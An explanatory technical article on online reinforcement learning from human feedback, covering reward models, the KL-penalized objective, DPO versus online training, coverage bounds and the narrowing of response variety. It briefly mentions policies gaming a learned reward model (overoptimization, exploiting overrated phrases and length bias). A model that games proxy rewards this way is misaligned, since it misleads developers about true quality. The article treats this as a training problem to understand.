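# Exploration and credit assignment in online reinforcement learning of language models with learned reward models

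## What happens in one round of online training against a reward model?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its output. Developers usually start with a model they have already trained to follow instructions by imitating good example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. People then compare responses to the same prompt, and the developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which response people will prefer. In the final stage, the language model generates new responses, the reward model scores each one, and an optimization algorithm changes the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely.

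In this final stage, the language model being trained is called the policy, a probability distribution over the responses to a prompt. The reference model is a frozen copy of the policy from before the stage began. The reward model's score is called a proxy reward because it is a stand-in for the quality it is meant to measure and can be inaccurate.

For mathematics and code, developers have largely replaced the reward model with a program that checks the answer or runs unit tests. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) call such checks the standard in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, but they still train on learned reward models for clinical counselling and creative writing. No program can verify a counsellor's reply, and a rubric covers only what its author thought to include. Elsewhere, training against a learned reward model comes at the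 end, as in the eight-stage Amazon recipe that *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes. RLHF is the last stage there because its reward is the easiest to game, and putting it late shortens the time the policy spends optimizing that reward. On Arena-Hard v2, a set of open-ended prompts with another language model as judge, that stage raised the win rate from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. Developers can also combine the two kinds of reward. One training run in *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) scores mathematics prompts with a checker and chat prompts with a reward model, whose scores are divided by 20 to bring the two scales closer together.

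### The reward model

The raw material is a set of comparisons. For InstructGPT, an early and influential family of RLHF models, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that labelers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and every ranking of K responses yields K(K−1)/2 pairs. To get from pairs to scores, most work assumes the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons. It supposes that each response y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), and that the probability of a person preferring y₁ to y₂ depends on their two scores, r₁ and r₂ for short, as follows:

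$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$$

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. The reward model, with weights φ, is typically the fine-tuned language model with its last layer exchanged for one that outputs a single number. Developers fit it by minimizing

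$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where y_w is the response that the labeler preferred and y_l the other one. If the reward model puts the winner two points ahead, the pair contributes a loss of about 0.13. If it puts the winner two points behind, the loss is about 2.13, and the weights move accordingly.

This loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt doesn't change any predicted preference. The absolute numbers therefore mean little. When Chang and colleagues ran one open reward model over several public datasets, the rejected responses in one dataset averaged 12.1, while the preferred responses in another averaged −4.2. These averages don't show which responses were better, because the training data only supports comparisons between responses to the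 same prompt.

The scores are also noisy. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Reward models trained on four groups of labelers predicted those labelers' preferences with 72.4% accuracy, and those of a fifth, unseen group with 69.6%. The small drop is reassuring about new labelers, but the test did not vary which model wrote the responses, and that model changes once training starts.

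### One round, in order

A round begins with a batch of prompts, which need no human labels. InstructGPT's final stage used 31,000 prompts. Chang and colleagues took 75,815 prompts from a public preference dataset and did not use its responses or labels in the training.

The policy then generates several responses to each prompt, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token at random according to its own probabilities. This random sampling is the only source of variety in the standard recipe. Baldo and colleagues drew 32 prompts per round and sampled 16 responses to each, for a total of 512 responses a round and a little more than 100,000 over 200 rounds. They sampled at temperature 1, which leaves the policy's probabilities unchanged. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) used 0.7, which favours tokens that are already likely.

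Next, the reward model takes each prompt with its response and returns one score. Developers often adjust the result before using it. Chang and colleagues lowered positive scores for over-length responses. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, advises against scoring responses that hit the length limit before they were complete, since reward models return unpredictable numbers for them; he suggests a fixed penalty instead. The most important adjustment is a charge for departing from the reference model:

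$$R(x,y) = r_\phi(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

In this formula π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the policy, with weights θ, gives to the response, and π_ref(y | x) is the probability under the reference model. A response that the policy now favours more than the reference model did loses some of its reward, and the coefficient β sets the price. (Some implementations put the charge in a separate term of the loss.)

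A score of 3 may be excellent for one prompt and poor for another, so the reward alone does not determine whether a response should become more or less likely. The algorithm therefore subtracts a baseline, an estimate of the expected reward, to get the advantage. Baldo and colleagues used the average reward over the responses to the same prompt as the baseline. If four responses earn 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, the average is 1 and the advantages are +1, 0, −0.5 and −0.5. The update then makes the best response more likely and the two worst less likely, and the second response contributes nothing to the update.

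The update follows the policy gradient, the direction in which a small change of the weights raises the expected reward J(θ) fastest. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, give it in its simplest form, which goes by the name REINFORCE:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\,(R(x,y) - b)\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

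The expectation is over prompts x from the prompt set 𝒟 and responses y sampled from the policy itself. R − b, the reward minus the baseline, is the advantage. The gradient ∇_θ log π_θ(y | x) is the direction in weight space that makes the response y more likely. Multiplying the two gives an update that makes responses more likely if they scored above the baseline and less likely if they scored below it.

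The formula relies on the identity ∇π = π ∇log π. The expected reward is a sum over all possible responses of their probability times their reward, so its gradient contains ∇π. Substituting π ∇log π turns the gradient into an average weighted by the policy's own probabilities, which can be estimated by sampling responses from the policy. This doesn't require differentiating the reward model or enumerating the responses. However, a response absent from the batch contributes nothing to the estimate, even if it would have received a high reward.

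Practical algorithms such as PPO and GRPO add limits on how far one batch can move the policy. The updated policy then generates the next batch. The formula requires every response to come from the current policy, but keeping generation and training perfectly synchronized would slow training badly, and Lambert notes that practitioners use nearly current samples instead. Baldo and colleagues generated responses and trained the policy in parallel, discarding any response more than eight updates old.

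### The policy that training aims at

Averaged over the batch, the adjusted reward R amounts to an objective that most RLHF work shares:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big]$$

The second term is the KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL, is the average of log(π_θ/π_ref) over responses sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy concentrates on responses the reference model rarely generates.

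This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take as their starting point:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r_\phi(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The ideal policy π* multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by exp(reward/β), then divides by Z(x), the sum of these products over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to one. Substituting π* into the objective turns it, for each prompt, into −β D_KL[π_θ ‖ π*] + β log Z(x). The second term doesn't depend on the policy, and the first reaches its maximum of zero when π_θ equals π*, so π* maximizes the objective. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt changes Z(x) but not π*, so the reward model's arbitrary zero point doesn't matter here.

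Suppose the reference model is 100 times as likely to generate response A as response B, but the reward model scores B half a point higher. With β = 0.5, the exponential multiplies B's relative probability by e, about 2.7, so A is still about 37 times as likely as B. With β = 0.05, the value used in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, the factor is e¹⁰, about 22,000, and B becomes about 220 times as likely as A. When β is small, a small difference in score can therefore outweigh a large difference in prior probability, whether the half point reflects real quality or an error of the reward model.

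Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the solution as a Bayesian update: the reference model is the prior, the exponentiated reward is the evidence, and π* is the posterior. They also show that without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or splits it among the top responses if they tie, even if the reward model is perfect. One reason for the penalty is therefore to preserve variety. Rafailov and colleagues add another, which is to keep the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate.

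The optimal policy π* has a known closed form, but computing it requires Z(x), a sum over every possible response. Training therefore approaches π* through samples, a few hundred at a time, and the closed form does not guarantee how close training gets.

### One action or many

In the formulas so far, the whole response is one action. The policy receives a prompt, picks a response and gets a reward, and the episode ends. Reinforcement learning researchers call this a contextual bandit. Each token can also be treated as an action. The state is then the prompt plus the tokens generated so far, (x, y_{<t}), and choosing token y_t appends it to the state. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) defines the per-token reward as zero for every token except the one that ends the response, which receives the full score. If the reward includes the KL penalty, each token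 carries its own share of the penalty, because the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.

Both views lead to the same objective. The environment is deterministic in both, since appending a token to a text always gives the same longer text; *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) identifies this as the main appeal of the bandit view. Neither view discounts later rewards. According to Lambert, the score belongs to the completed response, so there is no principled reason to give some tokens less weight because of their position.

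The bandit view treats the whole response as one action, so every token gets the same advantage. If each token is a separate action, another network can predict the final reward from an unfinished response, and different tokens can get different advantages. Ahmadian and colleagues consider this second approach unnecessary because no true reward exists for a partial response. Although the reward does arrive only at the end, a response may owe its high score to one paragraph, which the bandit view cannot represent.

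### Two meanings of "online"

Researchers use "online" in two senses. Ahmadian and colleagues say the reward model provides "online feedback", meaning that it scores new responses in each round, though it was fitted beforehand. Rafailov and colleagues, writing about bandit problems with preferences, use the word for settings in which the preference labels arrive during learning.

The Amazon recipe is online only in that it uses *fresh responses*, sampled from the current policy or one very close to it. Its reward model is a public one that stays frozen, and nobody judges the new text. In training with *fresh labels*, people (or an AI judge) also compare some of the new responses, and the developers use those comparisons to update the reward model. The InstructGPT paper describes a cycle of collecting comparisons on the best current policy, training a new reward model, and then training a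 new policy, although in practice most of its comparisons came from the supervised models and only some from policies trained by reinforcement learning. Baldo and colleagues take an intermediate approach in their main experiments, keeping the reward model fixed but having another language model inspect recent responses and write penalties for bad habits that the reward model seems to reward.

When the reward model is frozen, sampling more responses provides more information about which texts it scores highly, but nothing new about what people want. If the reward model overrates some phrase, more sampling makes the policy more likely to find that phrase, and no later round will correct the error. Fresh labels can correct it if someone judges responses that contain the phrase.

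According to Korbak and colleagues, training can go wrong because the target distribution does not match what people want or because the algorithm fails to approximate that target. Exploration and credit assignment are problems of approximation. Exploration is difficult because the policy learns only from responses it generates, so a much better response with a tiny probability may never enter a batch. Credit assignment is difficult because a single score for hundreds of tokens does not show which tokens contributed to it. Proxy shift is a problem with the target. The reward model's accuracy changes as the policy moves away from the responses that people compared, and its score can keep rising while true quality falls, which researchers call overoptimization.

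## Why train on fresh responses instead of a fixed dataset?

Generating and scoring new responses in every round makes online training expensive. A frozen reward model takes all its information about human preferences from a fixed set of comparisons, so developers could also train the policy on those comparisons directly. Offline methods do this, and the best known of them is direct preference optimization (DPO). Rafailov and colleagues derived it from the closed-form policy π* of the previous section. Solving that formula for the reward gives

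$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. With the trainable policy π_θ in place of π*, the reward model's loss becomes a loss for the policy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big], \qquad s_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

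DPO therefore treats β log(π_θ/π_ref) as the score of a response. Training becomes supervised learning on stored preference pairs, without a separate reward model or sampling new responses. DPO does worse than online training in most comparisons, although in theory the two have the same target.

### A response that nobody compared

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses. The reference model gives A and B a probability of 45% each and C the remaining 10%. Labelers compared only A and B, and preferred A three times out of four. With β = 1, the DPO loss is lowest when the policy makes A three times as likely as B. Both of these policies do that:

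| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Policy P | 67.5% | 22.5% | 10% |
| Policy Q | 7.5% | 2.5% | 90% |

The two policies have the same loss, even though Q almost always gives a response that nobody has judged. The loss constrains the ratio of A's probability to B's, but not the probability of C.

Online training has no comparisons involving C either, so the reward model's score for C is a guess. But that score determines C's probability in the target policy π*. If B scores 0, A scores log 3, or about 1.1. The target gives C about 5% if C scores the same as B, and about 14% if it scores the same as A. To reach policy Q's 90%, C would have to score four points above A. If a policy drifted towards C without such a score, it would start to sample C, and the KL penalty would push it back.

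### What the data must cover

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) states this difference as a theorem about coverage, which it measures by the ratio π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x). The ratio is large where a policy often gives responses that are rare under the reference model, and therefore rare in data sampled from it. Global coverage means that this ratio stays below some constant C_glo for every possible policy and every response. Since a policy can put all its probability on a single response, the reference model must give every response a probability of at least 1/C_glo. This is unrealistic for text, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10²³⁵ responses of 50 tokens. Local coverage requires the ratio to stay below a constant C_loc only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model.

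For both methods, the theorem assumes that the learned scores are accurate on the reference model's own responses, with a mean squared error of at most ε. Let J be the KL-penalized objective computed with people's true reward. Then the shortfalls from the best policy satisfy

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\text{DPO}}) \le O\big(C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big), \qquad J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\text{online}}) \le O\big(C_{\text{loc}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big)$$

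C_loc is never larger than C_glo and can be much smaller. Without global coverage, DPO has no guarantee. The proof again uses three responses, but now the reference model gives C zero probability. A DPO policy can be almost exactly right about A and B and still give C a small probability, which makes its KL divergence from the reference model infinite.

Online training avoids this because of the KL term. Suppose every score lies between −R′ and R′. The reference model earns at least −R′ on average and pays no KL charge. The best policy under the learned reward earns at most R′ and must do at least as well overall, so its charge cannot exceed 2R′:

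$$D_{\text{KL}}[\pi_{\text{online}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}] \le \frac{2R'}{\beta}$$

Online training penalizes the policy's KL divergence from the reference model, which keeps the policy in the region where local coverage is enough. Estimating this divergence requires samples from the policy. DPO's loss also contains the reference model and the KL coefficient β, but it compares the policy with the reference model only on responses in the dataset.

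The guarantee fails if the reward model can give unlimited scores, although developers usually clip or normalize them. Even with scores between −1 and 1 and β = 0.05, the bound on the divergence is 40, which is loose enough to allow a very different policy, and Song and colleagues note that C_loc can grow exponentially with the permitted divergence. Their negative result, that a terrible policy can fit the comparisons, is also a worst case. A neural network shares its weights across all responses, so training on A and B also changes the probability of C, sometimes for the better. In one of their examples, DPO can correctly raise the probability of a best response that is missing from the data because it shares features with the others.

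They also tested the role of the KL term directly with a method called hybrid preference optimization (HyPO). Each update computes the DPO loss on stored pairs, then samples responses from the current policy and uses them only to estimate and penalize the KL divergence. The new responses get no labels or scores. On TL;DR, a dataset of forum posts with human comparisons of summaries, HyPO raised the win rate as judged by GPT-4 from DPO's 42.2% to 46.4% for a model with 1.4 billion parameters, and from 44.4% to 50.5% for one with 2.8 billion. The KL divergence fell from 44.9 to 27.1 for the smaller model and from 69.0 to 49.0 for the larger one. HyPO's win rate was still below published results for PPO on the same task, so sampling for the penalty alone recovers only part of the difference between DPO and PPO.

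### The same loss with different data

Comparing DPO with PPO doesn't isolate the effect of fresh responses, because their losses differ too. DPO's loss has its own weakness, which *Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) proves for a broad family of similar losses. Under mild assumptions, if training moves the policy closer to the ideal on prompts where the reference model is poor, it also moves it away from the ideal on prompts where the reference model was already right.

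In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) used the same loss throughout and varied only the source of the responses. The loss was IPO, a squared-error loss related to DPO. They trained a "golden" preference model with 11 billion parameters to stand in for human judgement, and used it to relabel four public datasets. The offline policy trained on the relabeled pairs. The online policy trained on its own responses, which were compared in pairs by a smaller preference model fitted to the same relabeled data. The policies and smaller preference models each had 770 million parameters. To evaluate each policy, the golden model compared its responses with those of a fixed opponent on 2,048 prompts.

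Since more training moves a policy further from its starting point, the researchers compared win rates at equal KL divergence from that point. With both online and offline training, the win rate rose and then fell as the divergence grew. Online training generally had a higher win rate at a given divergence, and it reached a higher peak on all four datasets. The gap was clear on summarization and helpfulness and smaller on the other two. The offline runs had an advantage in tuning, because the researchers pooled offline results from several learning rates, penalty strengths and training lengths but used one fixed setting online.

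They then tested five explanations. The most obvious is that an online policy trains on a wider range of responses. To check this, they saved every pair and its label from the online run, then trained a new policy offline on the saved data. Training in the original order reproduces the online run, because the starting weights and the updates are the same. When the order was random, the policy did little better than with the ordinary offline dataset, even though it trained on the same responses as the online run. It came close to the online result only on Chat Arena, a dataset of chatbot comparisons. Performance held steady under light shuffling, then dropped sharply as the shuffling increased. So the timing of a response matters, but each response doesn't have to come from the latest policy.

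Higher-quality responses alone do not seem to make offline training work well. Tang and colleagues sampled new pairs from the finished online policy, which had a high win rate, and had the golden model label them. A policy trained offline on these pairs improved only slightly on its starting point. Data from the starting model worked better. Pairing one of its responses with one from an early online checkpoint gave better results than pairing responses from an early and a late checkpoint, even though the responses were of lower quality. Offline training seems to benefit most from responses close to those the policy already gives, and an online run also starts with such responses.

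A policy's accuracy in comparing responses was a poor guide to how well it wrote. A policy's probabilities can be used to predict which response in a pair is preferred, and after offline training these predictions were 60–70% accurate on the preference dataset, compared with 70–90% for separate preference models. The online policies stayed below 50% but wrote better responses, and among the offline policies accuracy correlated little with win rate. The probability of the preferred responses in the dataset also fell during training in every setting, most steeply offline. A policy can reduce the loss while both responses in a pair become less likely, as long as the losing response's probability falls more. The lost probability goes to responses outside the dataset, like C in the example above.

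The loss function matters more. When Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with simple imitation of the better response in each pair, online training still outperformed offline training except on Chat Arena. But with this loss, offline training on the shuffled online data roughly matched the online run, so the range of responses explains most of the difference in this case. Using larger policies of 3 and 11 billion parameters did not remove the gap either. The gap shrank slowly for ordinary offline data, and much faster for the shuffled online data on two of three tasks.

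These results don't necessarily contradict Song and colleagues, who explain the advantage of online training by coverage. Their theorem concerns every response an offline policy might move toward, whereas the shuffled dataset contains only those that one online policy gave. An offline policy trained on this dataset can still drift toward responses outside it, which the data can't correct. Tang and colleagues show that matching the online run's responses is usually not enough, but they don't show that coverage is unnecessary. Their results do count against an explanation based only on KL divergence, since online policies performed better than offline ones at the same KL divergence from the starting policy.

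### Judging may be easier to learn than writing

None of this explains why training on fresh responses works better. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that a reward model contains no more information about preferences than the comparisons it was fitted to, and that sampling from the policy adds none without fresh labels. They prove that online and offline training reach the same policy if the optimization is exact and the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of reward functions.

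They still found a difference in experiments under conditions close to those of the proof. On the TL;DR task, they fitted reward models and DPO policies of the same size to the same comparisons, starting from the same checkpoint. For the online version, they sampled 25 responses per prompt from the policy, ranked them with the reward model, and trained on the best and worst with the same DPO loss and number of updates. This beat offline DPO by 10 to 12 percentage points of win rate, and the margin stayed roughly constant when they used smaller fractions of the data. A round of the same procedure also improved a policy that had already finished offline DPO, without any new human judgements.

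They argue that better control of the KL divergence doesn't explain this, since both versions used the same form of regularization. Extra training samples don't seem to explain it either, because nearly tripling the number of prompts barely changed the win rate.

One explanation for the advantage of online training is that recognizing a good summary is simpler than writing one. A reward model only scores a finished text, while a policy has to choose each token with regard to everything that could follow it. DPO must learn all those choices from the preference comparisons. Online training can first learn the simpler reward model from the comparisons, then use computation to find a policy that scores well under it. This restricts the search to policies that are optimal for some simple reward model. In theory the comparisons determine both the reward model and the policy, but with limited data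 the reward model is easier to learn accurately.

Several measurements fit this account. Reward models predicted held-out comparisons more accurately than policies of the same size used as classifiers, and policies trained with DPO did worst. Reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries nearly as well as reward models of the policy's size, which suggests that judging summaries is simple.

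The account also predicts that the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this by limiting summaries to two words, which left hardly any planning to do, and online training gained only about one percentage point over offline DPO. They also tried using ROUGE-L as the reward, and online training brought no improvement. ROUGE-L measures how many words of a human-written reference summary reappear in the same order, so judging by it requires knowing the reference summary, and anyone who knows that summary can copy it out.

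Coverage could also explain the smaller gap in the two-word test, since a dataset can cover two-word summaries much more fully than long ones. This makes the test less decisive. The ROUGE-L result is harder to explain by coverage, but all the evidence comes from summarization with fairly small models. The online training was also mild, using a batch of responses sampled from the starting policy and labeled by a reward model. The results therefore support using a separate reward model more directly than they support constant resampling.

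### How fresh the responses need to be

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, varied the resampling itself. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, with DPO on 1,000 user prompts, and one public reward model chose the best and worst responses in every run. In the offline run all responses came from the starting model. In the others, the copy of the policy that generated responses received the latest weights after every 10 updates, every 5, or every single one. For comparison they also ran GRPO, a policy-gradient method, fully online. They evaluated the results on AlpacaEval 2.0, which reports a win rate corrected for length, and on Arena-Hard, with language models as judges:

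| Training | AlpacaEval 2.0 (judge: GPT-4-1106) | Arena-Hard (judge: GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO, new weights every 10 updates | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| DPO, new weights every 5 updates | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| DPO, new weights every update | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO, online | 75.2 | 54.3 |

The offline run used the same reward model, so its deficit cannot come from the lack of one. The easier-judging argument therefore explains only part of the benefit, and refreshing the responses during training helps in its own right. The responses need not be refreshed at every update, which agrees with Tang and colleagues' finding that light shuffling did no harm. Waiting ten updates may already be too long, since the run that did so trails the fully online one by seven points on Arena-Hard, though the two are about equal on AlpacaEval.

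How often the weights used to generate responses need refreshing depends on the task. On mathematics problems with a program to check the answers, Lanchantin and colleagues refreshed them only every 100 updates and got 58.9% on the Math500 benchmark, against 58.7% for fully online DPO and 53.7% for offline DPO. With the reward model, the same interval made training too unstable to use. The reward model also favoured long answers, and responses grew longer during online training, so some of the gain on chat prompts may reflect that bias despite the corrections for length. Lanchantin and colleagues tried only one starting model.

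Whether fresh responses work better than a fixed dataset can depend on the starting model. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM Alignment?* (2025) compared DPO on fixed pairs with DPO on pairs sampled from the policy during training. The sampled pairs were three times as effective as the fixed ones for Llama-3, but only 0.4 times as effective for Zephyr, another open chat model. To explain this, the paper proposes that training has an early stage, in which a model benefits from diverse responses, and a later one, in which high-quality responses matter more.

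That would make a fixed dataset most useful to a model whose own samples are too similar. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that responses from outside a model can expose it to behaviour it would not yet reliably produce by itself.

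## Does random sampling from the policy find better responses?

Newly sampled responses improve training only if some of them are better than what the policy usually writes. We assume for now that the reward model is fixed and accurate, so only the sampling matters.

Take a prompt for which the reference model gives one excellent response a probability of 0.001. The reward model scores it 5 points above all the others, which tie. With β = 1, the closed-form solution multiplies the response's relative probability by e⁵, about 148, so the ideal policy gives it

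$$\frac{0.001\,e^5}{0.001\,e^5 + 0.999} \approx 0.13$$

A group of 16 samples has a 1.6% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁶) of containing this response. In all other groups, the 16 responses earn the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing. It takes about 63 groups for this prompt, on average, to sample the response once, so a run that visits each prompt once or twice will almost certainly miss it. When the response appears once in a group, the group's average reward is 5/16 and the response's advantage is about 4.7, which produces a large update.

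In a real run, the other responses receive different rewards, and updates based on them also change the rare excellent response's probability. Training on good responses that resemble it makes it more likely, so the policy can reach it in steps. If it takes an approach that the common responses don't, its probability may fall instead. At a probability of 0.0001, it appears in 0.16% of groups of 16 responses.

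### What poor coverage costs

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, study how much of this difficulty a cleverer algorithm could remove. They measure coverage by the largest ratio between the ideal policy and the reference model:

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \max_{x,\,y} \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

In the example, the coefficient is 0.129/0.001, or 129. Rejection sampling needs roughly that many samples from the reference model to produce one sample from the ideal policy. If rewards span a range R, the coefficient can't exceed e^{R/β}, which is about 485 million when R = 1 and β = 0.05.

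Foster and colleagues count the responses an algorithm samples separately from the responses that need a reward label. Online DPO explores passively, learning from whatever the current policy generates, and in the worst case it needs on the order of C_cov reward queries. XPO, a variant that adds an exploration bonus to the training loss, needs only about d²/ε² queries even when coverage is poor, so data efficiency doesn't require good coverage. Here d is the number of features that describe a response, and ε is the permitted shortfall from the ideal policy.

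It is necessary for a short running time. With rewards in a range of 1, any algorithm that asks for rewards on fewer than an eighth of all possible responses must, in the worst case, draw a number of samples on the order of

$$\min\big\{\,C_{\text{cov}},\; e^{1/(2\beta)},\; e^{\beta^2 d/2}\,\big\}$$

The proof uses a problem in which one good response is hidden among many. An algorithm can sample from the reference model until that response appears, which takes about C_cov draws. It can also search for policy weights that would make the response likely, but the number of candidates grows exponentially with d. The bound holds even if the algorithm can sample from any policy. This is a worst case because the other responses give no information about which one is good, whereas real rewards often improve gradually.

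Querying a frozen reward model takes one pass through a network, so using fewer queries saves little compute. Using fewer queries matters far more when people supply the judgements, and some methods focus the labelling on uncertain responses. The bound on samples applies in both cases.

### SpannerSampling

Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that needs few reward queries and whose running time grows only polynomially with C_cov. It assumes that the policy has the form

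$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\langle \theta,\, \phi(x,y)\rangle/\beta}$$

where φ(x, y) is a fixed vector of d features and only θ changes. This corresponds roughly to a language model with every layer frozen except the last. The ideal policy must also have this form, which makes the difference between two responses' rewards a linear function of the difference between their features.

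The algorithm first collects a small, informative set of response pairs, called the "spanner". For each prompt, it draws a pair from the reference model and computes the difference between the two responses' features. If the difference points in a direction that earlier pairs barely cover, the algorithm queries both rewards, adds the pair to the set and moves to the next prompt. Otherwise it discards the pair and draws another, up to a limit. Only a bounded number of pairs can pass this test, so the number of reward queries stays bounded however many samples the algorithm draws.

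It then alternates between fitting and sampling:

1. It fits θ by least squares to all the reward differences collected so far.
2. For a new prompt, it draws one response from the reference model as a point of comparison.
3. It draws a second response from a policy that favours high estimated reward, but sets the estimate to zero wherever the spanner provides too little evidence. To do this, it samples from the reference model and accepts each candidate with a probability that rises with its estimated reward.
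4. It asks for the rewards of both responses, adds them to the data and starts again.

Ignoring logarithmic factors, the costs are

$$T_{\text{data}} \approx \frac{R^2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{d^2}{\min\{\varepsilon,\beta\}}, \qquad T_{\text{samples}} \approx C_{\text{cov}}\cdot\frac{R^2}{\beta^2}\cdot T_{\text{data}}^2$$

Coverage affects only the number of samples. These formulas describe how the algorithm's requirements grow and are far from practical guidance, since d² alone is about 17 million with 4,096 features. The algorithm also needs C_cov as an input, and developers would not normally know its value. It produces a sampling procedure built around the reference model, so generating each response after training still takes on the order of C_cov draws.

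Using extra samples in this way matters because an algorithm that explores only with policies of the form π_θ can't guarantee both few reward queries and a polynomial running time. Foster and colleagues prove this assuming that certain search problems take exponential time. The result covers XPO and every other method that adds an exploration bonus to the loss and then samples from the resulting policy.

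Exploring token by token can reduce the computation needed. If the ideal policy is at most twice as likely as the reference model to choose any given token, the ratio for a whole response of 50 tokens can reach 2⁵⁰, about 10¹⁵. The computation for a second algorithm depends on the largest ratio for one token instead of the ratio for whole responses. This algorithm must restart generation from chosen unfinished responses, and it assumes that the ideal policy's token probabilities have the same linear form, which the earlier assumption doesn't imply. Foster and colleagues call this result a proof of concept.

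### How training narrows the policy

Coverage by the reference model sets the starting point, but training changes which responses the policy goes on to sample. The usual measure of its variety is entropy:

$$H(\pi) = -\sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

Entropy is zero if the policy always gives the same response, and log N if it gives N responses equally often. Researchers usually average the entropy of the next-token distribution instead, since they can't list all responses.

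Reinforcing sampled responses can lower entropy even among equally good ones. Suppose a policy samples response A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, and that A and B earn a reward of 1 while C earns 0. The average reward is 0.9. If the policy stores one adjustable score (a logit) per response, the policy gradient changes each score in proportion to π(y)(r(y) − 0.9), which is 0.06 for A and 0.03 for B. A's score rises more than B's, although their rewards are equal, because the policy samples A twice as often. A therefore makes up a larger share of the next batch.

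*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this pressure to the goal of maximizing expected reward, which the KL penalty merely opposes. The penalty does contain an entropy bonus, as *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) shows by splitting it in two:

$$-D_{\text{KL}}[\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}] = H(\pi) + \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

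The exact optimum therefore keeps A twice as likely as B and gives a nonzero probability to every response the reference model can produce. This guarantees little variety, because that probability can be as low as one in a billion.

An update doesn't always lower entropy. If an unlikely response gets a high reward, the update makes that response more likely, which can raise entropy. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that performance could keep improving without entropy falling in training where a program checks the responses to set the reward.

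Training with learned reward models is well documented to reduce the variety of responses. Sun, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, cite Kirk and colleagues' finding that RLHF models gave less diverse responses than supervised ones. Sun, Chai and colleagues also measured diversity themselves, by sampling ten responses to each of 2,000 prompts and computing the share of word sequences that were distinct. On the TL;DR summarization task, RLHF reduced this share from 0.40 to 0.21 for Google's open model Gemma-2B and from 0.36 to 0.12 for the larger Gemma-7B.

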